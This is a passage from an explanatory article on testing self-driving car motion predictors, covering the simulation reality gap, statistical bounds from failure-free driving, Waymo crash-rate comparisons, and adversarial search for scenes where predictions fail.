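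Yadav and Meisen compared training in reactive traffic with training in replayed traffic. Reactive traffic led to over 23% fewer collisions in the first second of a drive, but replayed traffic gave better results in the last two seconds. Yadav and Meisen suspect that simulated drivers become passive over time, while recorded ones keep driving assertively. An even mixture of the two kinds of traffic worked best at most replanning rates. All of the tests used replayed traffic, so they do not show whether the network learned to negotiate with drivers who respond.

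### Drivers who never react and drivers who always yield

Whether the car merges safely in a simulator depends heavily on what controls the van. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), 29.73% of participating practitioners emphasised the "lack of dynamic simulation".

Many simulators replay recorded traffic, so the other vehicles do not react to what the software does. Suppose the human driver in the recording let a van go first, so the van never slowed down. If the software merges ahead of the van instead, the simulated van keeps going and hits the car from behind, whereas a real driver might well have braked. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls a simulated failure that would not happen in reality a false alarm.

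The opposite error, in which a simulator fails to expose a real failure, is more dangerous. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this false confidence. If the recorded human pulled in and the van braked, the van will brake in every rerun, even when the software-driven car hesitates on the slip road. Yadav and Meisen warn that a system can learn to wait for such guaranteed gaps instead of negotiating for space.

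Replay also made it possible for Bouzidi and colleagues to have a perfect forecast. Their simulated road users repeated the recording whatever the ego vehicle did, so the recording always matched their future motion. The experiment includes the forecast's effect on the car's own path but not on other drivers, so it tests only part of the feedback that Tran and colleagues studied.

Reactive drivers can be unrealistic too. Suppose the self-driving car merges 15 metres ahead of the van and stays at 15 metres per second, while the van is travelling 10 metres per second faster. A simulated driver who brakes at once must decelerate at 10²/(2 × 15), or about 3.3 m/s², to avoid a collision, which is firm but manageable. A human who takes one second to react has only five metres left and must decelerate at 10 m/s², which is more than most vans can achieve. A simulator with instant reactions would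 therefore show a safe merge where the real one would end in a crash. A predictor that expects every driver to yield would look excellent in this simulator because the simulated drivers always yield.

Rahmani and colleagues note that popular simulators mostly use replay or simple rules. The rules reproduce overall traffic flow but are poor at capturing differences between individual drivers. The outcome of the merge depends on those differences, since one van driver makes room early, another closes the gap and a third is looking at a phone. Learned traffic models can reproduce more of this variety. They are hardest to trust when the ego vehicle does something nobody did in the recordings, because there is no recorded reaction to compare with the simulated one.

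### Sensors, missing objects and scores near the ceiling

Many closed-loop tests of predictors, including those of Tran and Bouzidi, leave out the sensors. The predictor receives tracks with correct positions and object types. In such a test, Uber's software would never have changed its classification of the woman in Tempe, so it would not have discarded the history of her movement. A predictor can therefore pass thousands of simulated drives despite a fault that appears only when perception is unsteady.

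Generating camera and lidar data addresses this only if the perception software responds to it as it would to real data. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that images that look realistic to people can still produce different responses inside a network. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) built a collection of real and simulated motorway construction zones. Adding simulated scenes to the training data improved the perception and planning networks, but their performance still came mainly from real recordings.

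The same project shows that a simulator can lack ordinary objects. Its annotators tracked more than 500 trailers in 32 kilometres of real driving, but CARLA, the simulator it used and the most common one in research, had no trailers in its catalogue of objects. Drives simulated with that catalogue therefore could not test how a predictor handles a trailer.

Scores can also bunch together near the top of their scale. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the eight planners' NAVSIM scores for avoiding at-fault collisions were all between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, and their comfort scores were all at least 99.9. Such small differences are weak evidence of which planner is better. The collision score had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with the closed-loop result, compared with 0.83 for the route-progress score.

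A planner with a collision score of 98.5 causes a collision in at least 1.5% of the four-second clips, or about one every four and a half minutes of simulated driving. A score near 100 therefore does not mean that driving is nearly safe. Sun and colleagues had similar doubts about simulation scores when they introduced FluidTest.

Scoring rules also affect the ranking. The planner SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight and came third overall on NAVSIM, but fifth on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. With no change to its software, another planner, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.9 under one set of Bench2Drive rules and 73.9 under another, mainly because the two sets treat slow driving differently.

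### Checking the simulator against real driving

Engineers can test a simulator by running the same software through matching real and simulated drives. They might stage the merge on a test track, measure both vehicles' speeds and distances, and reproduce it in the simulator. They then compare the two drives by what the perception software detected, what the predictor forecast, how the car moved and whether it passed the test.

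It is important to compare the final verdicts. A better-looking image may make no difference to the driving, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car only just brakes in time. Suppose engineers run 200 matched merges and get these results:

| | Passed in reality | Failed in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in simulation | 180 | 6 |
| Failed in simulation | 10 | 4 |

The verdicts agree in 184 cases, or 92%, but the simulator missed six of the ten real failures. A simulator that passed every drive would have agreed in 95% of cases without detecting any failures. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all four numbers and separating routine scenarios from those close to the limit between pass and fail. Engineers also need to repeat the real drives, because no two real merges are identical and that variation should not be counted as simulator error.

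When the verdicts differ, engineers can look for the cause by replacing the simulated parts with real ones step by step. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared a pure software simulation, two set-ups that combined a physical vehicle with virtual elements, and fully real drives. This comparison lets engineers separate errors in how the vehicle moves from errors in what it perceives. The vehicle was a small-scale model driven indoors, so the differences may be larger or smaller for a full-size car.

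Matched drives can also correct a simulator's results without making the simulator itself more realistic. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a statistical technique called control variates. Engineers choose some scenarios at random and run them both in reality and in simulation, then run many more from the same pool in simulation only. The estimate of real performance is

real average + β × (average of all simulated runs − average of the matched simulated runs)

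where β depends on how closely real and simulated results move together. If the matched scenarios happened to be unusually easy, the simulated runs reveal this and the formula adjusts for it. A simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount does no harm, because the error cancels in the subtraction.

The gain depends on the correlation r between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulated runs and the best β, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − r² times its original value. Each real drive is then as informative as about 2.8 real drives without simulation if the correlation is 0.8, but only 1.1 if it is 0.3. A few hundred matched drives may contain no real crash from which to estimate the correlation for crashes.

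Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses, and only two tested a motion predictor. The review covers peer-reviewed research since 2018, so companies may have better unpublished evidence.

When a simulation is used to test a predictor, the hardest part to check is the behaviour of other drivers. On a test track, the other vehicle is driven by a professional who knows that the car being tested is a prototype, so their reaction is weak evidence of how an unsuspecting commuter would react. Recordings of many real merges are better evidence. Engineers can check whether simulated drivers yield as often as real ones at the same distance and speed, and whether they take as long to react. They should use recordings that were not used to build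 the simulator, or the agreement may only show that the simulator reproduces its own training data.

A check of this kind can become outdated when the software changes. If a retrained predictor makes the car merge into smaller gaps, the old comparisons may not include gaps that small, and the simulator could be wrong about the merges that have become common. Engineers would then need new recordings of drivers reacting to tight merges before they could trust simulations of those merges.

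## How much driving a failure rate requires

Road driving avoids the main weakness of simulation because the car encounters real drivers' reactions. But serious failures are rare, and showing that they are rare enough takes a lot of driving. The failure rate that a developer wants to establish determines the minimum amount.

### What a run without failures shows

Suppose a predictor fails in a proportion p of scenes, and engineers test it on n independent scenes. The probability that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)^n. A clean run becomes less likely as p rises, so it is evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians draw the line at the value of p that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

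(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The exact solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so p is roughly 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 334 |
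| 1,000,000 | 1 in 334,000 |

Correct predictions in six scenes rule out only failure rates above 39%, and only if the scenes are a random sample. The same bound applies to a fleet, with miles in place of scenes. For example, 30 million miles without an injury crash rule out injury crash rates above one per 10 million miles.

The limit rises to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, so a developer who sees one failure needs almost 60% more trials to support the same claim. A predictor also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. It passes one test in 20 if its true failure rate equals the target, and about three in four if its rate is ten times lower.

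### RAND's estimate and today's mileage

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this bound to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars' death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Google's test fleet, from which Waymo grew, had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

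That was the minimum, because it assumed no deaths. If a fleet's death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of demonstrating the difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the minimum for injuries, assuming none occurred, was only 3.9 million miles.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little for the 5 billion mile estimate, because about 43 deaths would be expected over that distance, and the 275 million figure does not use the normal distribution. But the objection holds for very safe cars. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, RAND's formula gives 177 million miles, which is less than the 275 million that a fleet with no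 deaths would need.

Waymo now drives 275 million miles, a distance that seemed out of reach in 2016, in about 16 months. It counts 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, up from just over 220 million three months earlier, and its fleet covers more than four million miles a week, so the total must have passed 275 million in July. Reaching that mileage does not complete RAND's test, which requires that none of those miles involved a death. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. RAND's benchmark also covers all American roads, including rural highways.

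### Waymo's crashes compared with those of human drivers

Less severe crashes are common enough for Waymo to compare its rates with those of human drivers. It divides the number of crashes it must report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, by its driverless miles. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

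The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, the standard method for counts of rare events, and do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
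| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The remaining doubt is whether the human benchmark is fair, which the intervals do not cover. For instance, the correction for unreported crashes is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, which is still large.

Results for a single city can be much weaker evidence than they appear. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the Atlanta area, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. At the human rate, cars would have only about two such crashes on average over that distance, with a 15% chance of none. The zero-failure bound allows a rate of up to 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22.

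In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published an independent comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, covering about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the description of each Waymo crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* counts 64 crashes that met this standard. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. By the same Poisson calculation, the 95% interval for this reduction is 60% to 76%.

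The two analyses agree overall but disagree about San Francisco. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, its best result among the five cities, while IIHS finds only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, a much smaller reduction than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. They count different crashes over different years, and Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as police-reportable may explain the IIHS figure. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but its human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco. The percentage for a city therefore depends heavily on how researchers estimate the human rate.

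Streetsblog also considers the human rate far too lenient a benchmark, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars without modern safety features. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven vehicles from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than those newer vehicles, and 92% fewer than all vehicles. No comparable data exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

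The record also covers only some roads. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so it does not cover the construction closures that led California to ban its cars from freeways. Eric Teoh, lead author of the IIHS study, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously (Carscoops, *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin*, 2026).

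### A failure budget for the predictor

A crash rate describes the whole car, not the predictor alone. Engineers can work backwards from the crash rate they are willing to allow to find how reliable the predictor needs to be. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. Allow one injury crash caused by a wrong prediction per 10 million miles. That would be about 15% of Waymo's current injury crash rate.
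2. Assume 20 relevant encounters per mile, meaning occasions on which another road user could enter the car's path within the next few seconds. Ten million miles then contain 200 million encounters.
3. Assume that one misprediction in 1,000 leads to an injury crash, because the others do no harm or the rest of the system copes. One crash then corresponds to 1,000 mispredictions.

The predictor may therefore fail 1,000 times in 200 million encounters, or once in 200,000. By the zero-failure bound, supporting that rate with 95% confidence takes about 600,000 independent encounters without a failure. At 20 encounters per mile, this is 30,000 miles, which Waymo's fleet drives in a little over an hour.

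The result depends directly on the third assumption, the share of mispredictions that end in a crash:

| Share of mispredictions that cause an injury crash | Tolerable misprediction rate | Failure-free encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000,000 | 6,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |

If engineers assume that 1 in 1,000 prediction failures causes an injury crash, but the real share is 1 in 100, a predictor that exactly meets its target failure rate will cause one injury crash per million miles, ten times the allowed rate.

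Measuring the share of mispredictions that lead to a crash on the road would not save driving either. To show that it is at most 1 in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 mispredictions without a crash. A predictor that fails once in 200,000 encounters takes 600 million encounters, or 30 million miles, to produce that many. Supporting the crash rate directly, without a budget, takes the same distance. The budget therefore saves driving only if engineers can estimate the crash share another way, for example by feeding deliberately wrong forecasts to the planner in simulation. The accuracy of that estimate would depend on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

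### When the encounters are not independent

The bound assumes independent trials, and traffic provides fewer of them than it seems to. A predictor that updates ten times a second makes 80 forecasts during an eight-second encounter, but they concern the same driver and mostly share the same errors. Encounters at one junction on one afternoon also resemble each other.

Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If the encounters come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between encounters in the same group, then n encounters are worth about n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 600,000 encounters are worth about 100,000 independent ones, which support a failure rate of 1 in 34,000 instead of 1 in 200,000.

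Faults that appear only in particular situations are a more serious problem, because the whole fleet shares them. Suppose one encounter in a million involves some unusual vehicle, the predictor always gets it wrong, and the car always hits it. There is a 55% chance that 600,000 random encounters include no such vehicle, and the misprediction rate is only a fifth of what the budget allows. Yet the fleet would crash once every 50,000 miles, 200 times the allowed rate, because every one of these mispredictions causes a crash, whereas the budget assumes that an average of one in 1,000 does. The two Waymos that hit the same towed pickup show that such faults exist, although real ones are much rarer than the one in this example.

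A better test therefore sets separate failure-rate limits for different kinds of encounter, such as cyclists, vehicles emerging from driveways and towed loads. This requires more data in total, because each kind needs its own run without failures.

### What counts as a failure

This budget cannot define failure as a benchmark miss. The best predictors miss about 12% of the road users on Waymo's benchmark, 24,000 times the tolerable rate, and most of those misses would be harmless on the road. But a 1.5-metre error at the driveway can cause a crash without counting as a miss.

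One workable definition of a prediction failure would be that another road user enters the space the car is about to use, and no forecast with a probability of at least 5% included this. The definition would also need to cover the opposite error, as in the Zoox crash, where the predicted entry never happened. A broader definition counts more failures, but a smaller share of them cause crashes. Engineers therefore have to use the same definition to count failures and to estimate the share that cause crashes, or the result is meaningless.

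Testers must also decide what counts as a failure before the test. Otherwise, when they see a failure, they may be tempted to conclude that nobody could have foreseen it, remove it from the count and treat the run as failure-free.

Definitions in crash statistics can also change. NHTSA's amended reporting rules took effect in mid-June 2025 (Waymo, 2025), so the fleet's record combines reports made under different versions of the rules. Waymo's main comparison uses injury crashes and airbag deployments, which are less open to interpretation than minor scrapes.

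### New cities and new software

A driving record from one city is weaker evidence about another, where the predictor meets unfamiliar junctions and local habits, such as how readily drivers let others merge. The record still has some value, because a cyclist in Austin moves much like one in Phoenix, but no formula determines how much weight it should get. A cautious developer would treat the first months in a new city as a new test of the encounters that differ most from those in the old one.

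Software updates raise the same problem more often. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions, arguing that splitting the data would weaken the statistics and that recent miles make up most of the total. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's overall effect on safety, but it is less useful for judging the current version, which may have a fault that earlier ones lacked, as Cruise's software did when one of its cars hit the bus.

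Crash counts can quickly show only large changes in the crash rate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, detecting a doubling of Waymo's injury crash rate after an update, with 95% confidence and 80% power, takes about 18 million miles, or under five weeks of driving. Detecting a 20% increase takes about 277 million miles, more than the fleet had driven in total by June 2026. Waymo would probably have replaced the software many times before driving that far.

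After a software update, developers can run the new predictor on the same 600,000 recorded encounters and count its failures again, whereas they cannot repeat the fleet's miles. But the recordings must stay out of training and tuning, and they become less relevant if the new software drives differently from the old.

### Splitting a vehicle's risk target into testable parts

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW did this kind of calculation for a real product, a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. They warn against the "approval trap", in which a company builds the whole system first and then tries to prove its safety by driving. They instead divide the acceptable risk among hazardous scenarios and then work out how often each part of the system may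 fail. Industrial safety standards such as IEC 61508 use similar numerical targets.

The framework starts from the requirement that injury rates with the system on must be lower than those of human drivers. Its worked example, which uses simplified numbers instead of BMW's real ones, assumes that humans cause 10 deaths per billion hours in the same conditions. In one scenario, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane:

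1. Fleet data suggest that this happens once every 50 hours.
2. If the system does not react, a collision is certain, and one in ten such collisions is fatal. The risk without any reaction is 0.002 deaths per hour.
3. The engineers allow this scenario one death per billion hours, a tenth of the human total.
4. The system may therefore fail to react in at most one of two million encounters.

Werling and colleagues estimate a failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), so they need about two million encounters without a failure. The stricter 95% bound would require six million, and neither number is feasible on a test track.

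The proposed solution is redundancy. Camera, lidar and radar each check separately for an obstacle, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. Suppose that in 1,000 test encounters the three sensors miss the obstacle zero, one and two times, respectively. Their estimated failure rates are then 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two miss the same obstacle is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. That estimated failure rate is still 22 times the scenario's target, but it would meet the target if all three sensors completed about 2,450 encounters without a miss.

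Nearly all of the reduction in required testing comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar can both struggle to separate a stationary object from its background. If a shared cause made two sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, the failure rate would be ten times the estimate, and 1,000 tests would have a 90% chance of missing the problem. The framework therefore has engineers search for shared causes, such as rain that shortens the sensors' range and reduces the tyres' grip, and build them into a statistical model.

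They then simulate the scenario many times with values drawn from that model. For very rare failures, they need methods such as importance sampling, which generates dangerous cases more often than they would normally occur and adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for this. In the example, the first simulation gave 1.12 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, more than seven times the human rate for all scenarios combined. The results showed that the car's speed caused most of the risk, so the engineers limited how much faster it could drive than the traffic in the next lane.

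The method is harder to apply to prediction. Three sensors can fail for different physical reasons, but three predictors applied to the same driver all lack the same information about what that driver intends. If they were trained on the same recordings, they will probably also have the same gaps. A check that does not rely on the forecast, such as keeping enough distance to stop, would be a more independent backup.

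BMW's product also avoids much of the problem because it drives in slow motorway traffic, where there are no driveways or oncoming cars. The framework recommends removing a function when its target looks unattainable, and one of its examples drops automatic lane changes for this reason. A robotaxi in a city centre cannot narrow its task in the same way.

### Is a good fleet record enough?

One could object that none of this matters if the cars rarely crash. Passengers and pedestrians care about injuries, not mispredictions, and a fleet's crash record tests the predictor together with everything that might compensate for its mistakes. The record shows 3 serious crashes where one would expect 58, so it may seem pointless to ask how often the forecasts were wrong.

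Crash data can show whether Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, and better prediction scores would add almost nothing to that evidence. But a company has to decide whether to release software before that software has a record, and a new competitor has no record at all. Waymo does not use its crash comparison to decide whether a release is safe enough. It uses separate tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

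A predictor can also be weak even when the crash record is good. In the budget, a predictor that fails once in 200,000 encounters, with one failure in 1,000 causing a crash, produces the same crash rate as one that fails once in 20,000, with one failure in 10,000 causing a crash. The second predictor fails ten times as often, but a very cautious planner compensates. If the company then makes the planner more assertive, so that one failure in 1,000 causes a crash, crashes rise tenfold even though the predictor has not changed. The company could have foreseen this risk by counting the predictor's failures, but not from the earlier crash record.

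Such a count also gives a much earlier warning when the predictor gets worse. At four million miles a week, the budget allows about 400 mispredictions and 0.4 crashes. If an update doubles the misprediction rate, the weekly count rises to about 800, which engineers would notice within days. Detecting the same doubling from crashes would take about 30 weeks, and investigators would first have to identify the crashes caused by mispredictions.

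## Searching for scenes in which the prediction fails

A developer can count a fleet's mispredictions only once the cars are driving. To find failures earlier, engineers alter scenes until the prediction is wrong. This finds rare failures far faster than random driving, but engineers can't calculate a failure rate from the number found unless they know how often each kind of scene occurs on real roads.

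### Why searching beats waiting

The Zoox crash in Las Vegas required a robotaxi travelling above 40 mph, a car creeping out of a driveway at right angles, and that car then stopping. Suppose three such conditions each hold independently in one driveway encounter in 100. All three coincide in one encounter in a million, so random testing takes about a million encounters to produce the failure once. A search program needs far fewer tries if it can measure its progress, for instance because the gap between the cars shrinks with each condition it gets right. It can then find the conditions one at a time, in about 100 tries each, or about 300 in total.

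The search is faster than random testing only because the gap changes in those near misses. If the gap stayed the same until all three conditions held, the program would have nothing to guide it and would take just as long.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the general procedure. Testers treat the system as a black box, which means they choose the inputs and observe the result without analysing the software. For the driveway, the steps would be:

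1. Choose a scenario space, meaning the quantities the program may vary and their limits. These might be the ego vehicle's speed, the other car's speed and the point where it stops.
2. Pick values and run the system.
3. Score how close the run came to harm. For collisions, a common score is the miss distance, the smallest gap between the two cars.
4. Use the scores so far to choose the next values, and repeat until the system fails or the computing budget runs out.

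Search methods differ mainly in the last step. For example, *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to predict where failures lie.

A search can be designed to find any failure, to find the most likely failure, or to estimate how probable failure is. Attacks that alter a road user's past path are usually designed only to find any failure.

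### Small changes to a road user's past path

A predictor relies on the last few seconds of a road user's movement, so testers can alter that history slightly and check how much the forecast changes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested three neural predictors this way on 100 random scenes from each of three datasets. They altered one vehicle's past path in each scene, moving no point by more than a metre, which keeps a car 1.7 metres wide inside a 3.7-metre lane if it started in the centre. They also kept speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's average, so that a real car could drive the altered path.

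The search ran for up to 100 rounds per scene. In each round, the program scaled the change back until it met the limits, ran the predictor and measured the error against the recorded future. It then used the network's gradients to find which way to move each point to increase the error. A second version, which used only the predictor's outputs, produced very similar results, so an outside tester could run the search without access to the network's weights.

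The attacks raised average displacement error by 167% and final displacement error by 150%. In 62% of them, the forecast moved by more than half a lane width on average. On the Apolloscape dataset, shifts of at most 20 centimetres still raised the average error by 86%. The most accurate predictor on unaltered paths was not the most robust. On Apolloscape, the average error of Trajectron++ rose from 1.31 to 7.11 metres under attack, while that of FQA rose from 2.37 to 5.64 metres.

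Zhang and colleagues also examined how a planner would respond, since a larger prediction error does not necessarily cause a crash. In one scene, another car drives alongside the ego vehicle and stays in its lane. After shifts of at most half a metre, the car is predicted to cross the ego vehicle's path. A planner that follows the logic of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, would brake at 12 m/s² to give way. This exceeds the software's limit for normal driving and risks a rear-end collision.

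These numbers probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the researchers compared the forecast for each altered path with what the driver did after the original path. If a car really drifts a metre towards the next lane, a lane change becomes more likely, and a human observer might predict one too. This objection is much weaker for the 20-centimetre shifts. The altered paths are also unusual but not outlandish. A simple detector of erratic acceleration flagged 88% of them, but also 27% of normal paths.

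In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used a model of how vehicles move to generate altered paths, which raised prediction errors by more than 50%. In simulation, some of these paths caused the self-driving car to leave the road or hit other vehicles. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained on such paths, which improved performance on altered paths by 46% but worsened it by 3% on unaltered ones. After such training, engineers have to search for failures again, because the old attacks have become training data.

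More recent tests show large differences between predictors. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) attacked three predictors trained on recordings of German roundabouts. The errors below are for the best of six predicted paths, and each attack was designed against the predictor in that row.

| Predictor | Miss rate, unaltered | Average error, unaltered | Error, shifts up to 0.25 m | Error, shifts up to 1 m |
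|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 51% | 1.74 m | 1.82 m | 2.32 m |
| AutoBot | 44% | 1.65 m | 14.48 m | 14.49 m |
| Wayformer | 26% | 1.36 m | 10.18 m | 10.23 m |

Wayformer is the best of the three predictors on unaltered data, but its error rises more than sevenfold under attack, while ADAPT's rises by a third. Schumann and colleagues also found that attacks designed against one predictor worked almost as well on others, and they warn that an attacker would not need access to the model in the targeted car.

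AutoBot and Wayformer may be reacting to the smoothing that the attack applies to every path it alters, rather than to the shifts in position. AutoBot's error is within two centimetres of 14.48 metres whether the limit on the shift is 25 centimetres or a metre, and whichever predictor the attack targeted. If the attack exploited a specific weakness in AutoBot, the error should grow with the limit and be largest when AutoBot is the target. Smoothing the paths without shifting them would settle the question. Either result would matter to engineers, since perception software in real cars also smooths its tracks.

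*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, a 2026 study, tested three kinds of model on recordings from real intersections. All had very low errors on unaltered data, but they differed in how sensitive they were to altered inputs.

### Removing road users who should not matter

Testers can delete a road user instead of moving one. If a parked car 80 metres away has no influence on a driver, deleting it should not change the forecast for that driver.

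Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Agents*, turned this into a benchmark using Waymo's dataset. Five people watched each 20-second scene and marked every road user who influenced the driving of the Waymo car that made the recording. The researchers kept every road user whom at least one of the five had marked, on average 13% of the total, and deleted the rest. They then had several predictors forecast the Waymo car's path. If the labels are right, the correct forecast is the same before and after the deletion.

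Deleting irrelevant road users changed the average error only slightly. For one predictor, MultiPath++, it rose from 37.6 to 39.5 centimetres. This average understates the changes in individual scenes, because the forecast improved in 43% of them. Ignoring direction, the error changed by an average of 14 centimetres per scene, or 37.5% of the original error. Across all the models tested, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%. In most scenes the error changed by less than 10 centimetres, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and in some by as much as eight metres. In one of these scenes the car turned right, but the deletion removed the right turn from the forecast.

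Deleting 87% of the road users also leaves an unusually empty street, a kind of scene that was rare in the training data. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted only as many irrelevant road users as there were relevant ones, the average change fell from 13 to 5 centimetres, so a large part of the effect depends on how many road users are deleted. However, some forecasts broke the rules of the road map after the deletion, which suggests that the network had been using parked cars to infer where the road was. If so, engineers can work on this dependence, which could also cause errors on real streets without parked cars.

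Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, repeated the test on two newer predictors, MTR and EDA:

| Predictor | Change in error after deleting irrelevant road users | Change after deleting relevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7% | 61.7% |
| EDA | 17.0% | 72.7% |

These predictors depend much more on relevant road users than on irrelevant ones, as they should. In the 2022 study, deleting relevant road users changed the error by 14.5 centimetres on average, only slightly more than the 13 centimetres for irrelevant ones. But a change of 13% to 17% is still substantial when deleting irrelevant road users should cause none.

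Jost and colleagues also estimated how much each neighbour helped or harmed the forecast. For the predictor QEANet, the miss rate was 48% with all neighbours included and 44% with only the helpful ones. Part of that gain is automatic, because the researchers used the recorded future to decide which neighbours were helpful. MTR's miss rate was the same in both cases.

Their result on retraining is more worrying. They trained five copies of QEANet on the same data with different random starting points, and the neighbours that were helpful to one copy overlapped with those helpful to another only about as much as chance would produce. A developer who retrains a predictor therefore cannot assume that the new copy has the same weaknesses as the old one, and has to rerun the deletion test on the network that will go into the car.

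### Letting a program learn to cause collisions

The first two methods alter a recording. Adaptive stress testing uses a simulated drive instead, where a learning program controls part of the environment and receives a reward for causing a collision.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) used a program to search for collisions between a simulated car and pedestrians at a crosswalk. At each step, the program chose how the pedestrians accelerated and how wrong the car's measurements of them were. If a run ended without a collision, the program lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian. It also lost points at every step for unlikely movements and measurement errors, so it learned to look for collisions that could plausibly happen. It found some, but they were easy to cause because the simulated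 driver ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on a much stronger system, a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the search program adds errors to the truck's perception of the car's position. The study compares random errors with adaptive stress testing and with DiFS, a method that trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. Both search methods first get 1,000 training runs.

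| Method | Test runs | Runs that ended in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |

The 94.6% measures how good the program became at causing collisions, not how often the truck crashes. The 2,000 random runs are better evidence of the crash rate. By the zero-failure bound, they put it below about 1 in 670 cut-ins, if position errors are as large as the team assumed. Those errors were an upper limit for an acceptable sensor, not measurements from a real one.

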